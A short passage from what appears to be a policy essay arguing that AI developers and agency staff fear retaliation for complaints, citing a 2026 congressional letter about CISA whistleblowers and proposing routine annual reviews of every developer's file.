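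Developers and officials may be too frightened to complain. A firm that accuses the FBI of favouritism still needs the FBI's warnings, and agency staff who report a problem may be punished for it. In March 2026 members of Congress asked about alleged retaliation against employees who had disclosed that a senior CISA official had failed two counterintelligence polygraph tests. Their letter, published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), also asked why the Department of Homeland Security had assigned the investigation to its own provisional unit instead of an inspector general. If a reviewer examined every developer's file each year, no firm would have to ask for a review, and officials could not tell which firm had raised a concern.
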